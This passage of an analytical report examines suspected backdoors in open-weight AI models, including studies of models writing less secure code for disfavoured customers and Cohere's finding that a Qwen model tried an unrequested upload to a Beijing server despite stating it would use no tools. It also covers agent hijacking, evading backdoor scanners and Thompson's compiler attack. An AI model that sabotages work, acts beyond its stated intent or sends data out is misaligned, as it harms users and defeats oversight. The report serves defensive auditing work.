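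If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor. They also give some support to the case for open weights, because the black-box result applies to any classifier and the white-box result only to special ones. An auditor who can only query a closed service can't rule out a signature-based backdoor, no matter how many queries return good answers.

### What an alarm means, and what a clean scan means

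Suppose that 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of clean models. If a hosting site scans a million models, 100 have backdoors and the scanner catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

so more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The same scanner is much more informative when there was already good reason for suspicion, as there might be with an unknown uploader's copy of a popular model.

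| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Backdoored models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 198,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | About 1 in 180 |

In the first row, half the alarms would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about 1 clean model in 10,500. Demonstrating that accuracy would require testing roughly 30,000 clean models without a false alarm, and Microsoft's team tested 13. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 13.

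False alarms do less harm when a scanner outputs a suspected trigger, because someone can test it. This gives the methods of Khilar and Bullwinkel an advantage over those that only give a score. Someone still has to rule out a watermark or an accident of training before accusing the developer. False alarms are a bigger problem for methods that check every input. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of prompts will raise about 50,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains one.

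A clean scan cuts the risk about twentyfold, as in the table, only if the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. If attackers have adapted and the scanner catches only 10%, a clean scan reduces the risk only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their own method does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

How much to trust a clean scan depends on who might have planted the backdoor. Someone who poisons web pages doesn't control the training and can't check whether the finished model will pass, so a scan is a useful precaution against them. But a dishonest developer, or anyone who alters a copy, can run a public scanner before releasing the model and keep retraining until it passes.

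## What tests of released models have found

Researchers have mostly tried their backdoor scanners on small models that they had altered themselves. Most evidence about the models businesses use comes from the cruder method of giving a model ordinary work and checking whether the result depends on who it is for. Three companies report that some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, and a fourth caught one trying to send a file to Beijing. All four sell products or services that such findings make more attractive, so the details of their tests are important.

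### Code for Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. Before each task it told the model who the code was for, in a phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It tried 120 such phrases and a version with none, five times for each task, which makes

$$121 \times 50 \times 5 = 30{,}250 \text{ responses}$$

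A second language model graded the security of each response on a five-point scale. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no phrase added, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the relative increase, which is 43%, as almost 50%. The absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

With only 250 responses for each phrase, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 16 points if the responses were independent. CrowdStrike also tried so many phrases that about six would pass the usual test of statistical significance even if none had any effect. But mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, made the code significantly worse. This makes the finding more convincing, because chance alone would be unlikely to produce significant results concentrated on subjects that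 Beijing censors.

The grading is a weaker part of CrowdStrike's test. The company checked the grading model against a human on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors would shrink a real difference rather than create one. But an app for a Tibetan bank may well contain the word "Tibet", so the grading may not have been blind to who the code was for. Removing such words before grading would show whether this mattered.

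In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. The app worked and looked finished, but it never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. Every repeat of the experiment produced severe flaws. When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service can explain the results. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In some of those cases, it first worked out a detailed plan for the task, then replied only that it couldn't help. A customer of a closed service could not tell whether the model or a filter had produced that reply, but CrowdStrike could attribute it to the model.

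CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training R1 to do so may have taught it to associate names like "Falun Gong" with bad things. The model might then behave badly in other ways when those names appear, including by writing careless code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

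Results from a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, give this explanation some support. The smaller model showed the same biases, often more strongly. A general attitude could show up in many of the training answers, whereas a narrow trigger would carry over only if those answers included it. This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek made both models and could have put anything in the answers.

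### Code for the US government

The main claim of Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) is that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer appeared to be the US government. Booz Allen is a US government technology contractor and has its own platform for testing AI models. In May 2026 it gave each model the same tasks with and without a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. The changes in the vulnerability score it used were very uneven.

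| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 | +20% for one, +5% for the other |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The claim about three models is literally true, but Qwen3-Coder accounts for most of the effect. Claude may take more care when it knows it is writing for a government. But the 18% change in its score could also be due to chance, in which case the 5% and 20% increases could be too, and Booz Allen gives no margins of error. Kimi's result is evidence against country of origin as the cause. The test included only one American model, so it is unclear whether Claude's result is typical of American models.

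The chart is based on less data than it appears to be. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 test runs, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because of refusals. That averages between seven and eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 customer descriptions, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the comparison in the chart probably had more data than the average.

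Leaving out refusals can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that half of a model's tasks are easy, with flaws in 10% of its answers, and half are hard, with flaws in 50%. The average is 30%. Now suppose that the model refuses three-quarters of the easy tasks when the customer is American. The average over the remaining answers is

$$\frac{0.125 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 50\%}{0.625} = 42\%$$

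That is a 40% relative increase, even though no answer got worse. Refusal counts for each task, with and without the mention of a US agency, would show whether something like this happened.

Booz Allen studied refusals separately. It asked the models to build tools for US agencies in two versions, such as a detector for the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon and one for the Russian group Cozy Bear. Because both versions were for US agencies, a model that refused only the Chinese one would be objecting to the subject rather than the customer. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". But in its own chart, the average refusal rates on the China-related tasks range from 2% to 80%, so no model refused every time, and at least one Chinese model refused no more than 8% of the time.

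According to the appendix, the models "did not generate backdoors", and Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. The quoted statement refers to backdoors in the code the models wrote, such as a hidden login. The models themselves could still have backdoors, because a backdoored model could respond to its trigger by making an ordinary-looking mistake.

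One response in the appendix suggests that bad code could arise without anyone planning it, when training pushes a model both to comply with a request and to refuse it. Asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 wrote in its reasoning that its rules forbade military work, then produced the code anyway, with six references to software components that don't exist.

Booz Allen nevertheless recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default and, like the House committee chairmen in November, compares them to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Its evidence supports testing Qwen3-Coder much more thoroughly, but does little to justify treating Kimi K2.5 the same way.

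### Apps that testers could break into

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by Hirundo, a company that sells a way of removing unwanted behaviour from a model's weights. Hirundo asked a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights to build a service where users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only the description of the customer. It then tried a set of ready-made attacks on each finished app instead of grading the code. At least one attack succeeded on 70% of the 190 apps for a US defence contractor, compared with 59% of the 190 for a Chinese one.

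Luria reports this as 19% more likely, and Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, repeated that figure. In absolute terms the gap is 11 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{190} + \frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{190}} \approx 0.049$$

so the 95% interval is 11 ± 9.6, or roughly 1 to 21 points. The true gap could be very small or nearly twice the size of the reported one.

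If the customer made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in 40. That would be respectable for a single comparison planned in advance. But Hirundo had four kinds of customer and two kinds of failure, which allow 12 comparisons, and its three headline results don't all use the same one:

- The US contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's.
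- In apps for a Hong Kong democracy group, a flaw that exposed each user's secrets to all the others was 28% more common.
- When the prompt also asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's.

The result with the security instruction comes from only 70 apps for the US contractor and 140 for neutral customers. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 14 points could plausibly be due to chance. Unless Hirundo chose these comparisons beforehand, they may include some that happened to look large.

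Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what Luria calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the tests. All three gaps disappeared, and on ten other programming tasks the edited model built working apps as often as the original. Luria presents this as proof that the political alignment caused the weakness.

This experiment is the most informative of the three on code, and nobody outside Alibaba could have done it without the weights. But its evidence is weaker than Luria suggests, because both the old gap and the new one have sampling errors. Even if the 11-point gap had fallen to zero, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −3 to 25 points, so chance could explain the change. The disappearance of the other two gaps adds some support.

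Hirundo also had no control, since it compared only the original model with the edited one. In one earlier experiment, teaching models to talk like pirates stopped most of the backdoors, so an edit unrelated to politics might have closed these gaps too. Hirundo could test this by making a harmless change of similar size to the model and building the apps again.

Luria also writes that Hirundo was the first to show that this kind of behaviour is in a model's weights, and calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors". But CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights without any outside filter, and neither CrowdStrike nor Booz Allen claimed to have found a backdoor in a model.

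The three studies do not independently replicate one another. Booz Allen borrowed much of CrowdStrike's design, including the wording of the prompt and the football club, but tested a later DeepSeek model. Booz Allen and Hirundo offer some confirmation of each other, since both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American customers, but their figures are not directly comparable. Booz Allen's 130% uses its own scoring system and compares code for a US agency with code for no named customer, while Hirundo's 19% compares code for an American contractor with code for a Chinese one.

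A university team with no commercial interest could settle much of this cheaply, because Hirundo's edited model is available on Hugging Face. Testing about 1,900 apps for each customer would narrow the confidence interval to plus or minus 3 percentage points.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to China. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere competes with Alibaba's Qwen models. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but it then gathered information about the machine it was running on and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload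 failed because the machine had no internet connection.

The report caused alarm because a major reason to run an open model oneself is to keep data in house, as Hugging Face did in July. But wherever its weights are stored, an agent that can run commands can also send data out unless something blocks it.

Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and calculated that there might be up to 100 attempts a week on a service with 10 million weekly agent actions. This estimate is rough, and if it comes from a single attempt, the true rate could plausibly be more than five times as high or nearly 40 times lower.

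To find out what had prompted the upload, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it finish. Some of the addresses it filled in were those of Alibaba's servers in China. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour, The Indian Express reported. Because of this steering, the test can't show how often the model does this unprompted, but it does suggest that the model had learned to connect such commands with Alibaba's servers. The model had also made the original attempt without a partial command to complete.

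Outside researchers offered an innocent explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments to make it a better agent. If those environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default. This explanation fits the upload well, since it contained only placeholder text and served no obvious purpose. However, a spy could also start with a harmless upload to test the connection.

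After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published its raw records and a script for reproducing the test. One researcher who studied the records found that the model can invent suspicious addresses but saw no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere doesn't claim there is one. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere described two possibilities, harmless remnants of training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and argued that nobody outside Alibaba can say which is right.

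Outsiders could probably test whether the uploads come from a leftover habit or a backdoor, because the weights are public. They could run the model on many isolated machines and put fake passwords and customer files on half of them. A leftover habit should produce the same pointless uploads on both halves. If the model sent the fake passwords, or tried more often on machines that appeared to belong to American companies, the innocent explanation would be much harder to believe. The main difficulty is the number of actions needed. At one attempt in 100,000 actions, collecting 100 attempts would take about ten million actions.

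### Evaluations by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, isn't entirely disinterested, though it has no product to sell. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced its results on DeepSeek by saying that "American AI dominates".

In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It built agents on the models and gave them malicious instructions designed to divert them from their work, an attack known as agent hijacking. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents ran malware and sent out users' login details. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past safeguards, the same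 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results exclude any extra protection that DeepSeek's own service may provide. One of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the comparison was not purely between open and closed models.

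Anyone can find a weakness to hijacking by testing, and any attacker can exploit it, so it isn't a backdoor. For most businesses it is probably a bigger danger than anything in the coding studies, because an attacker who can take over an agent with a malicious email doesn't need a secret trigger. The weakness also varies between Chinese developers. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 appeared more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

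In late 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points about 26% of the time when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. Booz Allen's published coding findings all come from English prompts. If political training harms the code, Kimi K2.5 might have looked clean partly because Booz Allen reported only on the language in which Kimi is less censored. Booz Allen also ran its tests in Mandarin and is still analysing the results, so it may already have the data to check this.

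CAISI's more recent work has concentrated on what models can do. CAISI (2026) evaluated the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the model about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked about as good as American models released two months before it. CAISI chose all its tests without regard to the results, and some of them aren't public. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because it could run the model on rented chips.

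UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But according to TechInformed, it never managed to run code of its own choosing in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them.

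CAISI's published summaries on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking don't mention any search for hidden triggers. This is a pity, because CAISI has the computing power to run large models that most academic researchers can't run.

### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that fits it | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoor | Code quality that depends on the customer | Training examples that pair certain customers with flawed code, or internal instructions to create them |
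| Side effect of censorship training | The topics in CrowdStrike's results | A copy saved just before the political training doesn't have the problem |
| Habits from training environments | The Alibaba addresses in Cohere's test | The same addresses in Alibaba's practice environments |
| Weak test design | Small samples and many comparisons | The effect disappears in a larger test with blind grading |

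More than one of these explanations may be right, since the findings are so different. Training environments are a good explanation for an upload to Alibaba's cloud but don't explain why R1 writes worse code for Tibet.

Deliberate backdoors can produce a much clearer pattern than anything these companies found. A programmer made a demonstration model called BadSeek by slightly changing the first layer of one of Alibaba's small coding models. According to the programmer's account on SoylentNews, BadSeek puts a malicious tag for one web domain into the pages it writes. This benefits whoever controls the domain. By contrast, any attacker could exploit the missing login check in the Uyghur app, and a trigger that raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27% would be of limited use to an intelligence service. A patient service might still prefer a weak effect because it is easy to deny.

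Censorship training explains CrowdStrike's results better than Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder, because Beijing suppresses Falun Gong but doesn't censor American agencies in the same way. Qwen3-Coder may have learned a general bias against the US government from its training text, or the 130% figure may be partly due to chance in a small sample.

Both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen included Islamic State among the customers, but neither reports how the code written for it compared with the code written for Falun Gong. If the code is equally bad for both, the model probably does worse work for any group it has learned to treat as bad, and Western models might do the same for groups their developers disapprove of. If the code gets worse only for groups that Beijing opposes, political training is a more likely cause.

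Saved copies from different stages of training would be the best evidence. If the problem appears only after training on political subjects, that training caused it, though somebody may still have intended the effect. Developers have these copies but seldom publish all of them.

### Whether anyone has shown a deliberate backdoor

Nobody appears to have publicly shown a harmful, deliberate backdoor in a widely used model. Intent is the one of the four conditions for a backdoor that none of these investigations establishes, as CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Cohere all acknowledge. The nearest thing to a public case is the unproven claim that Pliny's writing poisoned DeepSeek-R1.

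The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring. These tests used a few dozen obvious political phrases, which could have revealed a clumsy backdoor or one aimed at all American government customers. A competent attacker would choose a trigger that nobody would think to try.

Open weights let CrowdStrike rule out DeepSeek's filters, Hirundo edit the model, and others check Cohere's result without asking Alibaba, but nobody could use them to find out why the models behave as they do. Willison attributes this to secret training data, which makes it impossible to rule out that an open-weight model adds backdoors to the code it writes. With a fully open model, anyone could search the training data for Alibaba's server addresses or for flawed code written for American customers.

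## Checking where a model came from and limiting what it can do

Searching a model's training data helps only if the published data is what the developer used. Ordinary software has a similar problem, because people read its source code but computers run a different file, which a program called a compiler makes from that code.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explained how to hide a backdoor in that step. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that only the attacker knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But the compiler was written in the language it compiled, so each version could compile the next. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into the new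 version. After compiling this source once, an attacker could delete the alterations from it. Later compilers would still contain them and would still add the password to the login program, with no trace in any source code.

Thompson's moral was that no amount of checking source code protects people who use code they can't trust. Twenty-five years later, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect the attack. Let $C(s, X)$ be the program that results when compiler $X$ compiles source code $s$. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler $A$ is supposed to be what $A$ itself produces from its published source $s$. The tester takes an unrelated compiler $T$ and makes

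$$B_1 = C(s, T), \qquad B_2 = C(s, B_1)$$

$B_1$ and $A$ contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them, but they should do the same job because both come from $s$. So when $B_1$ compiles $s$, its output $B_2$ should be exactly the file that an unaltered $A$ would produce. If $B_2$ and $A$ match bit for bit, $A$ corresponds to its source. If $A$ contains Thompson's alterations, the files will differ because $B_2$ doesn't contain them.

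Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a backdoor. Compilation must give the same result every time. The compiler $T$ can be slow and unfit for daily use, as long as it has no backdoor that affects the test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers to escape detection. A match doesn't show that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

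### Retraining a model as a check

The flyingpenguin blog suggests that the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data whose origin somebody has vouched for. The training data and code correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. The blog gives no example of anyone retraining a model this way.

Only fully open models let outsiders check the training data, but some good ones exist. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion weights, with its training code and the means to reconstruct its data. Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion weights, with its data, code and saved copies from different stages of training. The institute also has a tool that searches Olmo's training data for passages that match the model's answer word for word. If an Olmo model tried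 to upload a file to an unexpected address, anyone could search the data for that address.

Retraining is expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Apertus read 15 trillion tokens, so repeating the run for its largest version would take about

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If an H100 chip manages 400 trillion a second in practice, that is 4.4 million chip-hours, or $11 million at $2.50 an hour. A government could easily pay that for a model it relied on, but most customers could not.

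Even then, the new weights wouldn't match the old ones. Chips round after each addition, so the order affects the result slightly, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. These differences grow during training. In 2024 Megha Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly on different chips by recording how borderline values rounded, but their largest model had only 117 million weights.

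Without an exact match, a tester has to compare how the two models behave, and a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary tests. The retrained model may be more useful as the clean reference in Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which compares a suspect model's activity with a clean one's. But if the poison is in the published data, the retrained model will have the backdoor too, and somebody would have to search the data for the poison. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which would make up about one token in 36 million of Apertus's training text.

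Repeating only part of the training takes less computation than repeating all of it. An auditor could start from one saved copy of the model, train it on the data the developer says came next, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers keep such records as evidence of how they trained a model, but other researchers have since found ways to fake them.

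Secretly added documents would also be hard to catch this way. Suppose a developer divides a run of 260 billion tokens into 1,000 segments and hides one poisoned document in each of 250 segments. An auditor who repeats 20 random segments has a 99.7% chance of repeating at least one poisoned segment. But a document of 1,680 tokens makes up only about 1/155,000 of its segment, so its effect may be too small to distinguish from rounding. If the developer puts all 250 documents in one segment, the effect is easier to see, but the auditor has only a 2% chance of repeating that segment.

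Thompson's backdoor passed from one compiler to the next, and something similar may happen with AI models, because developers often train new models on text written by older ones. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls, then had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but generally only if both models had started from the same base model. The experiment passed on a preference rather than a backdoor, but it suggests that developers should generate training data with an unrelated model where they can, much as Wheeler's test uses an unrelated compiler.

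### What each check proves

Most buyers will never retrain a model, but they can use several cheaper checks.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | The file is the same as the one with the expected hash | The original may contain a backdoor |
| Digital signature | Someone with the publisher's key approved the file | The publisher may be dishonest, or someone may have stolen the key |
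| Safe file format | Loading the weights runs no hidden program | The model may still behave badly |
| Bill of materials | The supplier has declared these components and ancestors | The list may be false or incomplete |
| Lineage test | Two models are probably related | The relative may or may not share a particular flaw |
| Repeated training steps | The declared data gives roughly the recorded result for those steps | The data may be poisoned, or the problem may be in other steps |

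Users can check a file by comparing its cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with a trusted record. The usual kind of hash has about $10^{77}$ possible values, so in practice an altered file never matches. But if an intruder can change both the file and the hash on the download page, a match doesn't show that the file is genuine. A signature solves this, because the intruder would also need the publisher's private key. Signatures don't help against a dishonest publisher. In the xz attack, Jia Tan had become a legitimate maintainer and signed the malicious releases with a valid key.

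Safe file formats address a problem that has occurred many times. Developers used to distribute most models in pickle, a Python format that can hide a program. Silicon Sands News (2026), a newsletter for investors, reports that a researcher at the security firm JFrog documented more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. One gave the attacker control of any computer that loaded it. A 2023 outside audit of safetensors, a safer format, found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. By April 2025, scans of 4.47 million model versions had flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, but a flag is only a reason to look more closely. These scans check files for harmful code and do not check the weights for backdoors.

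A hash also verifies only the files it was computed from. Silicon Sands News points out that the same weights can give different answers after compression or on different software. A company that tests a model should therefore record the compressed version, software and settings it used, and test again if any of them changes.

Buyers have to take a bill of materials largely on trust. National cyber agencies jointly advise organisations to ask suppliers for one and to keep registries of verified models, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The chairmen of the two House committees also want a standard for where models come from, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (2026). An accurate bill of materials for Cursor's Composer 2 would have listed Kimi K2.5 as the base model. The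 public learned of Kimi's role only after an independent developer identified it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Lineage tests can catch a supplier that leaves out part of a model's history. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues developed tests for whether two models started from the same random weights. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair, including some where one model had been trained much further. This is much clearer than the result for Nvidia's Nemotron models, where the scores of different groups overlapped. But the tests compare weights directly, one pair at a time, so an auditor needs both models' weights and must already suspect a particular parent. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers shares no weights with it and could pass as unrelated.

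### Containing a model that may be untrustworthy

An organisation can also limit the harm a model could do if all these checks miss a problem. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concluded from Thompson's lecture that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do.

DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted (Uren, 2026). It said it also checks files' hashes, permits only secure formats and relies on overlapping guardrails. The company's own account is evidence of what it intends, but not of how well these limits work.

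A company might use a model to handle customers' refund requests. Under the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs, the model can propose a refund but can't pay it. An ordinary program checks that the order exists, belongs to this customer and cost no more than, say, $20. That program never reads the customer's message, so clever wording can't affect its checks. It also needs a daily limit on total refunds, because a malfunctioning model handling 50,000 conversations a day could otherwise give away $1 million in $20 refunds.

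Network isolation stops a model from sending data out, as it did when Qwen tried to upload a file in Cohere's test. But any connection that remains can be a way out, and OpenAI's agents got out in July through the software-installation service that their isolated machines could reach. Copying approved packages onto the machine beforehand instead would be safer but would make the agent less useful.

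Companies also need a replacement they have tested. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash could keep using its copy of that model while it prepared a replacement if the developer withdrew it, but six months would be a long time to rely on containment if somebody found a backdoor. Silicon Sands News sensibly recommends rehearsing a switch and measuring how many days it takes.

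### Flaws in code that people accept

Containment is weakest for coding models, because people take the code out of the isolated environment to use it. CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 write an app for a Uyghur group, and the app lacked a login check. Running the model on an isolated network would not have fixed that flaw, and replacing a model doesn't repair code it has already written.

Independent review is the main defence. Suppose a model writes 10,000 changes to a company's software and hides a flaw in 100 of them. A reviewer who catches 90% of the flaws misses ten. A second reviewer with the same success rate would reduce this to one if the two made mistakes independently. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, five flaws get through.

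The second figure may be more realistic when both reviewers are AI models, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. Using related models would be even worse. A company that wrote code with Composer 2 and checked it with Kimi K2.5 might have thought it was using two independent models, when one was built from the other. Containment therefore also depends on knowing where each model came from. A human or a conventional scanner should also check the most sensitive parts of the code, such as logins and payments. Companies should record which model wrote each change, so they know what to review again if somebody later finds a problem with that model.

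Other harmful outputs can pass through permitted channels. A wrong drug dose or a biased loan decision may look just like a normal answer, and limiting the model's access to files does not prevent either one.

Containment also protects only the organisation that uses it. Criminals who make a model refuse less often won't limit what their own copy can do. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite an assessment in which testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400.

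### The Semgrep dispute and closed models

Two weeks before the July letter, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argued that even open weights are far harder to verify than ordinary software. Analysts can take a program apart to see what it does, but nobody can do this with a model or reliably detect a backdoor in one. Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, called for independent auditors and provenance standards. It applied the argument to every model whose history outsiders can't examine, wherever the model comes from.

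flyingpenguin agreed about auditors and provenance but thought the rest of the argument missed the point. On its view, the important question is whether a file is intact and how somebody made it, not whether people can read it. Users of an open model can at least check its hash, which users of a closed service can't.

Semgrep is right about backdoors in models, since the best scanners have worked mainly on small models with simple backdoors. But it is too optimistic about ordinary software. It suggests that analysts can fully describe a program's behaviour, whereas Wheeler considered repeated in-depth reviews of large compilers' executables impractical.

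flyingpenguin is right that hashes expose altered copies, but they don't protect anyone from a dishonest developer. The blog also cites Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, which can't help a tester who doesn't have the trigger. Its proposal to retrain models would be a better answer, but only for fully open ones.

The blog's strongest point is that closed services can change without notice. It says that Anthropic admitted making three unannounced changes that affected Opus 4.7's behaviour in April 2026. But the blog also reports that Anthropic denied changing the layer that runs the model, so this is not evidence that it secretly replaced the weights.

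A buyer of a closed model can verify that the answers come from the provider's servers, but not which weights produced them. Repeating the same test questions regularly can reveal large changes, and a lineage test based on the model's answers may give some idea of which models it was derived from. The buyer can also ask for a bill of materials, but can't compare it with the weights. The company's security certificates usually cover how it protects its systems and data, not what its models have learned.

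Closed providers could give customers more assurance about their models without publishing the weights. Some recent chips can sign a statement of what software a machine has loaded. A provider could publish a hash of its weights and use this feature to prove to customers that the weights haven't changed. The blog's claim that closed weights rule out independent auditing is too strong. Semgrep wants companies to let outsiders check their data, filtering and training, and a closed developer could agree to that as easily as an open one.

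Without such arrangements, buyers can negotiate for advance notice of changes and the right to keep using an older version for a time. They can also limit the model's permissions, review the code it writes and keep a replacement ready, as they would with an open model. They usually can't put a hosted model on a network with no outside connection, because every request must reach the provider.
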